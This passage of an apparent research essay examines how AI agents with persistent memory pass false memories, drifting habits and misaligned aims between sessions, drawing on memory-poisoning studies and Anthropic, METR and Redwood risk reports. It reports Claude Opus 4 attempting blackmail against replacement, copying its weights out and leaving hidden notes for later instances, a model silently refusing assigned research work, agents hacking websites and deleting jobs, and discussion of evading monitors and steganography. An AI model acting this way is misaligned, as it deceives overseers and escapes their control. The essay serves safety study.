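They paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. 500 of the memories were about how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and 200 were about what it does with its tools. They tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

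| | Memories about conversation | Memories about actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A later session loads it, for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| A later session loads it, for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| The model acts on it once loaded, for a related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| The model acts on it once loaded, for an unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |

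In the first row, the model itself selects what to save, while in the loading rows a separate model selects which memories to include. The researchers measured loading and use separately from saving so that they would have enough cases for each model. When they combined the stages, the false memory took effect in 41% to 74% of conversations on related subjects and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. It took effect in at most 5% of unrelated requests.

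Testing is harder because a false memory affects related requests more than unrelated ones. A tester could copy a contaminated store, run a standard set of questions against it and find almost nothing wrong, because few of the questions would relate to the false memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to save a false memory, and saved only 6.5% of those about actions. But once such a memory was in its input, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. So testing what a model will write is a poor way to predict how it will treat notes that another model, or an older version of itself, has written.

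The harness also affected how many false memories a model saved. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's product, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Extra instructions against saving memories from documents worked very well for some models and poorly for others. With the best-optimized instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6% of the false memories about conversation, but 65% when the researchers adapted the planted text to the defence.

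The study has several limits. Another language model judged the outcomes, though it agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the agent tasks. Some of the product set-ups relied on leaked or reconstructed instructions. Each session contained only one planted document. The researchers did not systematically test whether users could fix the problem by reviewing, correcting or deleting memories. They also tried the method on the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites, where it worked in 22 to 24 of 25 attempts, but they had chosen examples that had already succeeded. Since the researchers were trying to make the models fail, the results don't show how often a harmful note appears in ordinary use.

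### Drift without an attacker

A store can also change an agent's behaviour without an attack. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more engaging, but they also become more toxic. The paper argues that tests on fixed sets of inputs miss such effects because they arise only when outputs return as inputs.

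Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for similar changes in agents that learn from their own records. They gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary programming problems, and the agent wrote down strategies that had worked. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

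Another of their experiments followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. As in the 1% calculation, one session's record changed the sessions after it. But one simulated case doesn't show how often such a record appears.

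Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of experience records by hand, each suggesting a shortcut that had earned good feedback but was wrong for the new case. Seven leading models never gave an unsafe response without these records, but gave one about 72% of the time on average with them. Telling the models to treat the records only as references reduced the average to 51%. Because the researchers wrote the records to be misleading, the result shows how readily models follow a bad record, not how often an agent would write one.

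A larger study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), kept the weights fixed and collected experience only from harmless tasks. It tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, on the web and in a simulated household. In all 21 comparisons, the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose after they gained experience, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

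A longer input alone might make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out in this part of the study, where the agents added to their memory as they worked.

| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Extra text of the same length |
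|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So most of the increase came from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and most involved records of how to carry out a task. Such records contain many examples of going ahead and hardly any of stopping. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, even though each was harmless by itself. Safety did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents also refused more harmless requests.

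*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply, even though each step of storing and retrieving has worked as designed.

This kind of drift is hard to measure because the agent's inputs can change over time too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its violations increased over time. Violations by an agent with no memory also increased, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore built up the memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and asked the same 40 questions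 at each stage without saving the answers. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer that they could trace to stored material and the agent without memory gave a safe one.

Violations generally became more common as the memory grew, but the memory's design made a large difference. On the two invented workplaces, systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. In a separate test of agents with access to a user's files and credentials, violations rose with the amount of harmless material in memory for all seven combinations of model and platform. With the same weights, GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other.

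The researchers chose many of the questions because these had caused trouble in a trial run, so the percentages are not rates for everyday use. The count also leaves out any cases where memory made an unsafe answer safe. The upward trend is better evidence than the percentages themselves, and it also appeared, at lower rates, on randomly chosen questions.

Most of the models in these studies are at least a generation old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the effect runs in the same direction across several memory designs and kinds of work. In the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the change often comes from many entries that each look harmless, so there is no single bad note to find.

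### Which part a reset restores

Engineers can reset several parts of an agent system, and each kind of reset leaves something unchanged.

| Reset | What returns to an earlier condition | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new session | The context | Weights, stores, the outside world |
| Going back to an older model | The weights | Stores, the outside world |
| Restoring a store from a saved copy | That store | Other stores, and copies of its contents elsewhere |
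| Restoring a whole sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) | Files and running programs inside it | Anything the agent changed outside it |

*SecondChance* shows what can happen when a fresh model takes over an environment where something has already gone wrong. Dokme and colleagues collected 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line. They restored the environment to the moment just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when the researchers told it what was wrong and how to repair it. On one set of tasks, 84 continuations passed the usual success test, but 40 of them left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. The models also had the transcript of the earlier work, which a real reset would have erased.

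Resetting the store can work very well if someone knows what to remove. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a planted record had corrupted a model's answer, deleted the record, and reran the search and the answer with the same model and question. More than 90% of the corrupted answers returned to normal. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the information that controls whether a stored memory is still valid to use. In a selected set of cases from one benchmark, corrupting this information lowered correctness by about 41 percentage points, and restoring it recovered about 39. On a second benchmark, scores fell by 31 points and recovered 26.

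In both studies the researchers had caused the damage and knew where it was. An operator usually has to search for it or wipe the whole store, which always removes the bad note but also removes everything useful. In the 1% example, restoring a clean store after every seventh session would reduce the share of sessions in which the agent misbehaves from 37% to about 3%, but each restore would also erase the corrections and project facts saved during those seven sessions.

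*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a store that contains 30 planted entries. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back. By design, doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting every entry that came from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries looked like plausible facts. So a good reset depends on records of where each entry came from, which the operator has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

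Bad entries can also multiply. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry stays in the store, from propagation, in which a later session reads it and copies its content into new or previously harmless entries. After propagation, deleting the original no longer removes its content. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that finds and removes individual bad entries. The method stopped the attack completely when 10% or 15% of the store was contaminated, but failed at 24% and above, where the bad entries no longer stood out as exceptions. For those cases, the paper suggests rolling back the whole store instead.

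Newer tools make such rollbacks easier. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that saves an agent's environment at chosen moments, including some of its state on remote services, and can return to any of those moments or branch off from it. *Belayer* (2026), which restores agents after failures during training, shows that external systems are harder to roll back. It can restore an agent's files and running programs because its sandbox stops the agent from changing anything external. The paper also warns against recovering by running the agent's actions again, since many actions have a further effect each time, as when a repeated payment command pays twice.

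Most deployed agents are useful because they change external systems. Restoring a mailbox from last week's copy doesn't recall the messages the agent has sent since. Sometimes no repair is possible. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues checked whether the actions available to an agent could correct each of their 129 errors. They found a correction for 57, proved that none existed for 15, and could not settle the other 57.

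### Testing sequences and replaying failures

Someone who accepts all this can still defend Claim 2 by changing the tests. If single sessions with clean stores miss the problem, developers can run several sessions in a row with the same store. To catch the 1% note, testers need only add a second session to each test, and 300 such pairs have a 95% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. Three runs of 100 sessions have about the same chance.

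Researchers already have methods for testing agents' memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested memories as they grew, and *MemoryDojo* follows harmful entries across successive sessions. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) tests agents with persistent memory by fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied tests, and finds failures that simpler tests miss.

Developers can also draw their tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. In its study of GPT-5.4, replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Replay also made the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. Signs of this were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common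 in traditional alignment tests as in real use, but within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate in replayed conversations.

This brings P_test much closer to P_use, but a gap remains for agents that write to a store. Recorded inputs contain what the old model wrote, whereas after release the new model will read notes it wrote itself. Testers can learn how it behaves with those notes only by letting it run long enough to write them.

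Such runs require many sessions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand 100-session histories contains a failure, testers need about 3,000 histories without a failure, or 300,000 sessions. The original test used 3,000 single sessions, a hundredth as many. The result also covers only histories of that length. Shao and colleagues' service agent would have seemed stable in any test that ended at round 50.

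Testers also can't try every history. Even if each session had only two possible effects on the store, 100 sessions would allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. Testers can rely on a sample only if it resembles what will happen in use, and they can't sample the documents that colleagues will add next year or the methods of an attacker who studies the finished product.

Testers can save some effort by testing stores instead of the histories that produced them. The model's next input depends only on the environment's current state, so two histories that leave the environment in the same state are equivalent from then on. The order of events may also matter less than their content. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the past interactions, violations still rose with memory size for most designs, though one design that stores memories in a tree improved considerably.

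A related reply is that engineers can investigate a failure by replaying it. If they saved the exact input, including everything loaded from the store, they can give it to the same model again and expect the failure to be as likely as before. They can then remove one note at a time to find the cause. If the model carries a recurrent state between calls, they would need to save that too. To follow the failure through later steps, they also need a copy of the store, because the agent may read more of it.

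Replaying even a good recording doesn't reproduce every failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues studied 536 failures of systems in which several agents work together. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and rerunning only the rest raised this to 81%. The failure appeared in all three attempts for 41% of cases with full reruns and 52% with replay. The researchers had set the model's sampling to its least random setting, but model and tool responses after the chosen point could still vary. Replay also requires engineers to reset, isolate or restore any external state that affects the run.

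Saving a complete copy of the store with every input takes space. The copies also contain whatever customers have told the agent, so a company that has promised not to keep a customer's data can't save it for replay. Replay begins only after somebody notices a failure, and in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests of agents with access to credentials, no agent pointed out its own unsafe behaviour.

An operator can look for trouble earlier by checking what the harness has loaded before the model responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this for office assistants. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations caused by memory, but their figures imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. The operator can also copy the live store at regular intervals and run tests on the copy, with questions chosen to match its contents. This tests the agent in its current state, which no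 test before release can do. The result applies until a session next writes to the store.

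## Whether plans and aims spread from one session to others

Developers cannot test every input, so some sessions will go wrong. A single session can do only limited harm, but if it leaves behind an aim or a plan that other sessions take up, many copies of the model may end up pursuing it. Claim 4, that instances cannot coordinate or pass on plans, would rule this out.

The claim matters most in risk reports, where developers publish arguments and evidence that a deployed model's risk is acceptably low. Anthropic has addressed the question several times since 2025, and its argument has changed as its models have become more capable.

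### A goal in the weights and a goal in a file

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first risk report, found a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions at odds with what people intend. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) says that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. Anthropic also says the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals "stable across interactions", although it might still take "clearly-misaligned actions in rare isolated contexts".

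Sessions that share a goal through their weights could work towards it without communicating. A rare, isolated action looks much less worrying because it seems to end with its session.

But a goal can also be stable across interactions because a file carries it from one to the next. In that case, a lasting problem could start in a rare, isolated context. The pilot's table of contents has no section on this possibility.

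### The February 2026 argument

Four months later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 addressed spread directly. It distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model pursues across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations and does nothing to further or hide it elsewhere. Anthropic calls its case that the model lacks the second kind "somewhat weaker", because it depends on which situations the testers tried.

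Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which emails prompted the model to attempt blackmail. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and that the engineer was having an affair. The researchers instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The same emails might prompt blackmail in another session that received a copy.

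In February, Anthropic considered two kinds of information that could do damage by spreading. One is unusual text that misaligns any session that reads it. The other is a complex plan, such as a list of steps for different instances to take, with signals they could use to recognize one another. Anthropic gave a five-step argument that neither would spread far.

1. A session that goes wrong is very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within its own context window, so it needs other sessions.
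2. To reach them, it has to push code, send internal messages, ask users to post something on social media, or use some similar channel. These channels carry plain text, and automatic monitors or employees watch them.
3. If a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across it.
4. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people could probably stop the spread in time.
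5. The first attempt to spread something may fail, or may cause erratic behaviour that people notice, before any attempt succeeds.

Instances could also do without these channels if each worked out the same plan for itself. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 too weak at reasoning without visible text to keep working out a complex plan again undetected. It also thought the model unlikely to send complex plans by steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text). Anthropic applies this second judgment to sessions with memory, compaction or subagents (helper instances that a model starts), but acknowledges having no direct evidence that the model does not generally write in coded language.

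None of this requires sessions to be cut off from one another. Anthropic names several channels that a model can write to, including Claude Code's compaction feature, and argues that they are narrow and visible. Ending a session still helps because it clears the context, so a plan can continue only through text that people might read. Anthropic's defence of Claim 4 therefore relies on a version of Claim 5, that people can read whatever is carried over.

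### How much the argument covers

A simple calculation shows why the number of sessions matters. Suppose each session that receives the information has an independent chance q of drawing somebody's attention. The chance that nobody notices after n sessions is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is only 1%, this probability is about 37% after 100 sessions and 5% after 300, but still 97% after three. The argument therefore gives real assurance that plans won't spread widely, but very little about a single handover. There, Anthropic depends on the first step, that a few sessions can't do enough damage.

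The value of q also depends on what is spreading. Anthropic wrote about "large" and "unusual" pieces of information. A plan with steps and signals for a hundred instances would look odd to almost anyone who opened it, but a note saying that a security check is unreliable would not, and q for the note might be close to zero in every session that read it. Most of the drift in the experiments on stored experience came from unremarkable records like this. So the argument applies much better to coordinated plans than to bad habits. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a footnote, where it says its case about safeguards doesn't directly address simple misaligned actions scattered over many sessions. For those, Anthropic relies mainly on its evidence about the model's goals and abilities.

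How fast information spreads depends on the channel. A message that employees pass along may take days to reach hundreds of sessions. A line in a file that every new session loads could reach that many in a morning, and people would then have only as long to respond as the harm takes to happen. However, people can easily open and check such a file.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had put only modest effort into finding out how reliably people report bad behaviour, and that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end. It says it also had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside customers' sessions beyond voluntary reports.

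The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered all the company's models and included a section on propagation with the same title.

### What METR disputed

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed a February 11 draft of the Opus 4.6 report and then Anthropic's revised version. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

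METR raised one issue with the propagation argument. Anthropic's automatic monitors are also language models, and METR thought that text that triggers misalignment, or a signal that instances use to coordinate, might plausibly work on the monitors too. This would lower q in the formula above for all the sessions at once, so a larger n would help less than the formula implies. METR graded the issue minor, meaning the disagreement is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

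In its first review, METR raised two other minor issues with the same argument. It accepted the reasoning for Anthropic's internal use but not for outside use, because misalignment could spread among customers' sessions and then reach the company. It also wanted Anthropic to separate the claim that people would catch a large spread from the claim that a large spread nobody caught would not be catastrophic. METR removed both issues after the revision.

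METR objected more seriously to a claim that supports the propagation argument. Anthropic had not directly measured how well Opus 4.6 could reason without visible text when testers tried hard to bring out that ability. METR graded this gap significant because some preliminary results suggested that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring with its visible reasoning turned off. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall claim about the model's limits. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all Claude Code use, up from 10%.

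METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR reports that the only change was to make the description of one minor issue less revealing.

### What changed in April and August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applied the same argument to Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Much of the wording is the same, so the changes are easy to see.

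| | Opus 4.6, February | Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| What one session can do | Very unlikely to have the means for a catastrophe | No such statement |
| Channels between sessions | Plain text that monitors or employees watch | Text that monitors or employees watch, though some might be unreadable and models might find other channels |
| Who would notice | A human operator | A human operator or a researcher on AI control |
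| What noticing achieves | People could probably stop the spread in time | Lower risk where attacks take days or people can repair the damage |
| Spread outside the company | Not considered in this argument | Less monitoring, but low risk because few customers have the model |
| Overall risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

The missing first step matters most. The February argument was that a misaligned session needed other sessions to cause a catastrophe, so stopping the spread would also prevent the catastrophe. In April, Anthropic stated that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its list of routes to harm, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of them. A harmful session might therefore not need to recruit others, and a good argument about spread would settle less of the overall question.

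The April report also gives reasons for confidence that depend on the model's limits. Anthropic considered the risk from unreadable messages low because Mythos Preview didn't seem to encode its reasoning during training, and because recent models often struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor can't decode. It accepted that instances might plan together on the open internet, but thought that getting past its internal safeguards would take more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed. The next model may not have these limits, so arguments about the channels themselves would stay valid for longer.

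Another part of the April report depends on instances being unable to coordinate. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to do harm and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it acts exactly once is

n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is largest when p = 1/n. That maximum is about 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. So with three or more opportunities, even a model that tuned its rate perfectly would be more likely than not to act either never or more than once, and repeated attempts give monitors more chances to catch it. Memory matters here because an instance that knew what others had done would no longer be making an independent choice. Anthropic allows for this by making an exception for attacks in which the first attempt changes later prompts or the weights. If sessions can pass on plans, then, this estimate becomes weaker as well.

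Anthropic published its next company-wide report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk "low", up from "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason but maintained that its arguments would probably still support the older rating.

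The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) outlines the August case as eight claims. The most important is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them undermine oversight on purpose. Many of the other claims depend on it, because they rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. One of these is that a model that does harm will probably try more than once, some attempts will probably fall where monitors look, and people will then probably detect at least one and probably be able to respond. Anthropic restricts this claim to reversible harm from its own internal use.

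*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes another claim, that models are highly unlikely to misbehave widely in deployment if they never did so in training. Spread between sessions is the most direct challenge to this claim, because a behaviour that never appeared in training could pass from one session to another. Neither this outline nor thezvi's long review mentions a separate argument about such spread. In both, the case rests mainly on what models can do without anyone noticing.

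### Redwood Research's forecast

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, puts much more weight on spread. Its *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls spread the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model works against its developers across its deployment.

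The argument starts with a model whose aims are mostly harmless. Occasionally an instance takes on an ambitious aim of its own, perhaps when somebody gives it an unusually ambitious task in the real world. Tests before release may never produce that situation. Most aims would disappear with the session, but an ambitious long-term aim gives the instance a reason to recruit other instances, since more workers make success more likely. Redwood Research calls such aims "sticky".

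An instance could pass on an aim deliberately. It could also do so without planning to, because models tend to continue behaviour they find in their input. If one session's work in a shared codebase shows a bad tendency, a later session may continue it. Redwood Research also describes a more drastic possibility, in which an instance gains unauthorized access inside the company and changes what other instances receive.

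Redwood Research expects this problem to appear before deceptive alignment because it takes less skill to get started. A deceptively aligned model comes out of training with a dangerous goal and has to conceal it through nearly every test. If a dangerous aim arises only after release, the model has nothing to hide during those tests. An instance still needs skill to spread the aim and act on it without people noticing.

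Redwood Research's main real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as a character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. The case shows that a strange trait can become common after release. It is weaker evidence that the trait spread through the internet, because instances with the same weights and instructions can produce the same words without reading one another's posts. The behavior was also public and showed no sign of a long-term plan.

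The author grades several companies' documents on whether they deal with spread. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 contain no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 doesn't either, though it gives much more of the relevant evidence, for example about monitoring. Meta does better in its report on Muse Spark by combining its evidence into an overall assessment, but it doesn't mention spread. Only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview passes, with an analysis that Redwood Research calls "largely good". (The author describes it as the only company report to discuss spread for a particular model. But Anthropic had already done so for Opus 4.6, in much the same words.)

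Redwood Research criticizes even the Mythos report because its overall assessments never refer to the section on spread. It wants Anthropic to add spread to its list of routes to harm and to discuss whether a model's motives stay the same over a deployment. The author thinks Anthropic currently makes the implicit assumption that a model's motives at the start are representative of its later ones.

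In the post, Redwood Research also answers two reassurances. The first is that no earlier deployment has shown any attempt at spread, so the next probably won't either. Redwood replies that greater ability is what would make spread possible, so the lack of attempts by weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones. The second, which is close to the fifth step of Anthropic's February argument, is that attempts would come at random and therefore mostly at bad moments, when people would notice. Redwood replies that a misaligned instance with no good opportunity might not try at all, so the attempts that do occur could be concentrated where they are most likely to work.

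Redwood Research broadly accepts Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview and considers the whole scenario "quite unlikely right now", because current models lack the necessary reliability, stealth and long-term planning. The two disagree about how long those limits will last. Redwood Research expects them to stop being a barrier soon, and expects companies to give models more ways to retain information at the same time.

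### Notes for later instances

The most cited example of a model trying to reach later instances of itself comes from an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved during development. Before releasing the model, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine the snapshot. Apollo found it "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The snapshot also fabricated legal documents and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo considered its rate of deception so high that it advised against deploying that version, inside or outside Anthropic.

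The test conditions were far from ordinary use. In most scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never gave the model the instructions a helpful assistant would normally get. Some scenarios had obviously artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." The snapshot was also severely prone to obeying harmful instructions, and Anthropic thought this explained most, but not all, of what Apollo saw. Anthropic had no results for the finished model on the same tests, but based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed that model behaved roughly like its other released models.

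In a separate fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for military work for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. The model copied its weights to an outside server, then openly left a log explaining the decision and described the log as documentation for future instances. Anthropic says the evidence stretched "the limits of plausibility" and that such behaviour was rare and hard to produce.

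These tests show a model writing for later instances, and another test in the Anthropic system card shows how a model can respond to notes presented as an earlier instance's. The finished Opus 4 was told that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's control and where to find a file of notes on its earlier efforts. It opened the file and continued the project without questioning whether it should. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to the user, who in this case was supposedly an earlier instance of the model. Ordinary training had hardly discouraged the behaviour, and Anthropic added countermeasures only very late, so it was still largely present in the released version.

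But nobody tested the two steps together, with one session leaving a project and a later session continuing it. Apollo observed only the writing, in an early snapshot. In the test of the finished model, another model had invented the scenario, including the unauthorized project. Opus 4 generally avoided starting such projects itself. The results make the full sequence easier to imagine, but a model that continues a project it finds under way may still be very unlikely to leave one for later sessions.

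### A refusal in a notebook

Anthropic's August report describes a case from real work. According to thezvi, Anthropic was running a controlled experiment to find new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned, so that researchers could study them. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. It did not make this refusal clear to the people in charge, who discovered it three days later when someone reviewed the notebook by hand.

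The account by thezvi describes a refusal and how Anthropic found it, but it doesn't describe one agent writing down a doubt about the task and another adopting it. If doubts did pass from one agent to others through the notebook until all of them refused, this would be a good example of spread through an ordinary working document. But the agents had the same weights and the same uncomfortable assignment, so each could have refused on its own. Anthropic could find out by giving the assignment to fresh agents, some with the original notebook and some with the doubts removed, and comparing how often each group refuses.

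What the model refused to do also makes the case ambiguous, because a model can use the same channel to pass on a harmful plan or a reasonable objection to one. thezvi asks whether Anthropic really wants Claude to agree to invent ways of making models misaligned, and suspects a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than a failure of alignment. Still, thezvi agrees that a model that declines a task should be open about it.

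However the refusal arose, the delay matters for Anthropic's February argument, which assumes that people have at least a few days before a catastrophe becomes irreversible and will probably come across the relevant text in that time. Here, people took three days to come across the text, although it was in a notebook they could read. That delay is a minor nuisance when an experiment stalls, but it could use up most of the time available in an emergency.

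thezvi gives other reasons to doubt that people would notice. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models had open access to the internet by mistake in 141,006 runs, and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI. In another incident, an agent started more agents in a computing cluster with sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them. It came to light because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The Next Web reports that 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the company's bioweapon filters over eleven months.

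None of these cases involved an aim spreading between sessions, and two of them concern tests and contractors' chats, where Anthropic's safeguards may differ from those for its internal agents. But they show that something can happen on a very large scale and leave plenty of records, yet go unnoticed for a long time. A visible channel therefore protects people only if somebody checks it and recognizes what they see.

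Anthropic monitors its models more closely than it used to. In February, its automatic monitoring of Claude Code covered at least 10% of prompts from most users. By August, one monitor was checking all output produced in extended reasoning mode for most internal users on the most common agent harnesses. Researchers were also reading about 50 of the most concerning runs by hand each week, according to thezvi.

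### Rare events in many sessions

Information can pass between sessions and affect what they do. Researchers planted false memories that changed later conversations, and coding agents arranged truces through commit messages. Neither the Opus 4 tests nor the notebook shows how often a harmful aim spreads without anyone planting it, because the testers built situations to provoke bad behaviour and the notebook is a single case.

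In the April report, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had been dishonest about working around an obstacle, or had tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At that rate, a billion completions could still include up to 2,000 such episodes. Anthropic found no connection between these episodes and any hidden goal, and they are not attempts to spread anything. But if an equally rare event could leave behind an aim that other sessions adopted, that event might have many chances to occur in a large deployment.

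Secrecy is harder to measure. People could read the notes, logs and notebook entries in these cases, and Apollo's testers found even the notes that the model had meant to hide. This is partly because people can only report the messages they find. Anthropic therefore has to show that its models couldn't hide a complex plan if they tried, so METR's objection about missing measurements matters more than its minor one about monitors.

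The evidence that harmful spread works in practice is the weakest of all. Apollo thought the early snapshot's attempts would probably all have failed outside the test. The Grok episode was conspicuous, and the refusals interfered with a single experiment. For a plan to succeed, a model would have to carry it through many handovers, adapt it to events its first author did not foresee, and get it past people and monitors. The million-move Hanoi experiment shows that separate calls can carry a plan through many handovers when people design the system for it. None of the cases in the risk reports shows a model doing all three on its own initiative.

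## Which claims survive, and on what conditions

Very few conclusions about a model that keeps nothing between calls hold in every deployment. One is that writing to a store doesn't by itself change the weights. Another is that a call with no write access leaves no trace through its tools, although its answer still goes to someone, and the user or the harness may save it.

Any stronger claim depends on where text goes after a call to the model ends. The five claims therefore have to cover the model, its data stores, and the people and programs that move text between them.

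### Tracing writes to later reads

To check whether erasing memory isolates one session from another, an operator can make two lists, one of every place a call can change and one of every place that supplies part of a later call's input. The operator then traces whether a change to anything on the first list can reach anything on the second.

The intermediate steps are easy to miss. A person may paste an answer into a document that an agent opens next month. A scheduled job may copy text from one database to another, or start a new session with text from an old one. A training pipeline may collect transcripts for the next model.

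Erasing the model's memory isolates its sessions only if the operator blocks every path from a write in one session to a read in a later one, or resets a store on that path before the later read. Read-only access blocks a path by preventing the write, and a disposable sandbox resets the store. Turning off a product's memory feature blocks one path and leaves the others open. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals, which the agents could save for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory feature, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

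A path can also run through the user. According to the same survey, agents sometimes talk as if something they have stored about a user were true, and the user's reply then reinforces the stored profile.

### Noninterference

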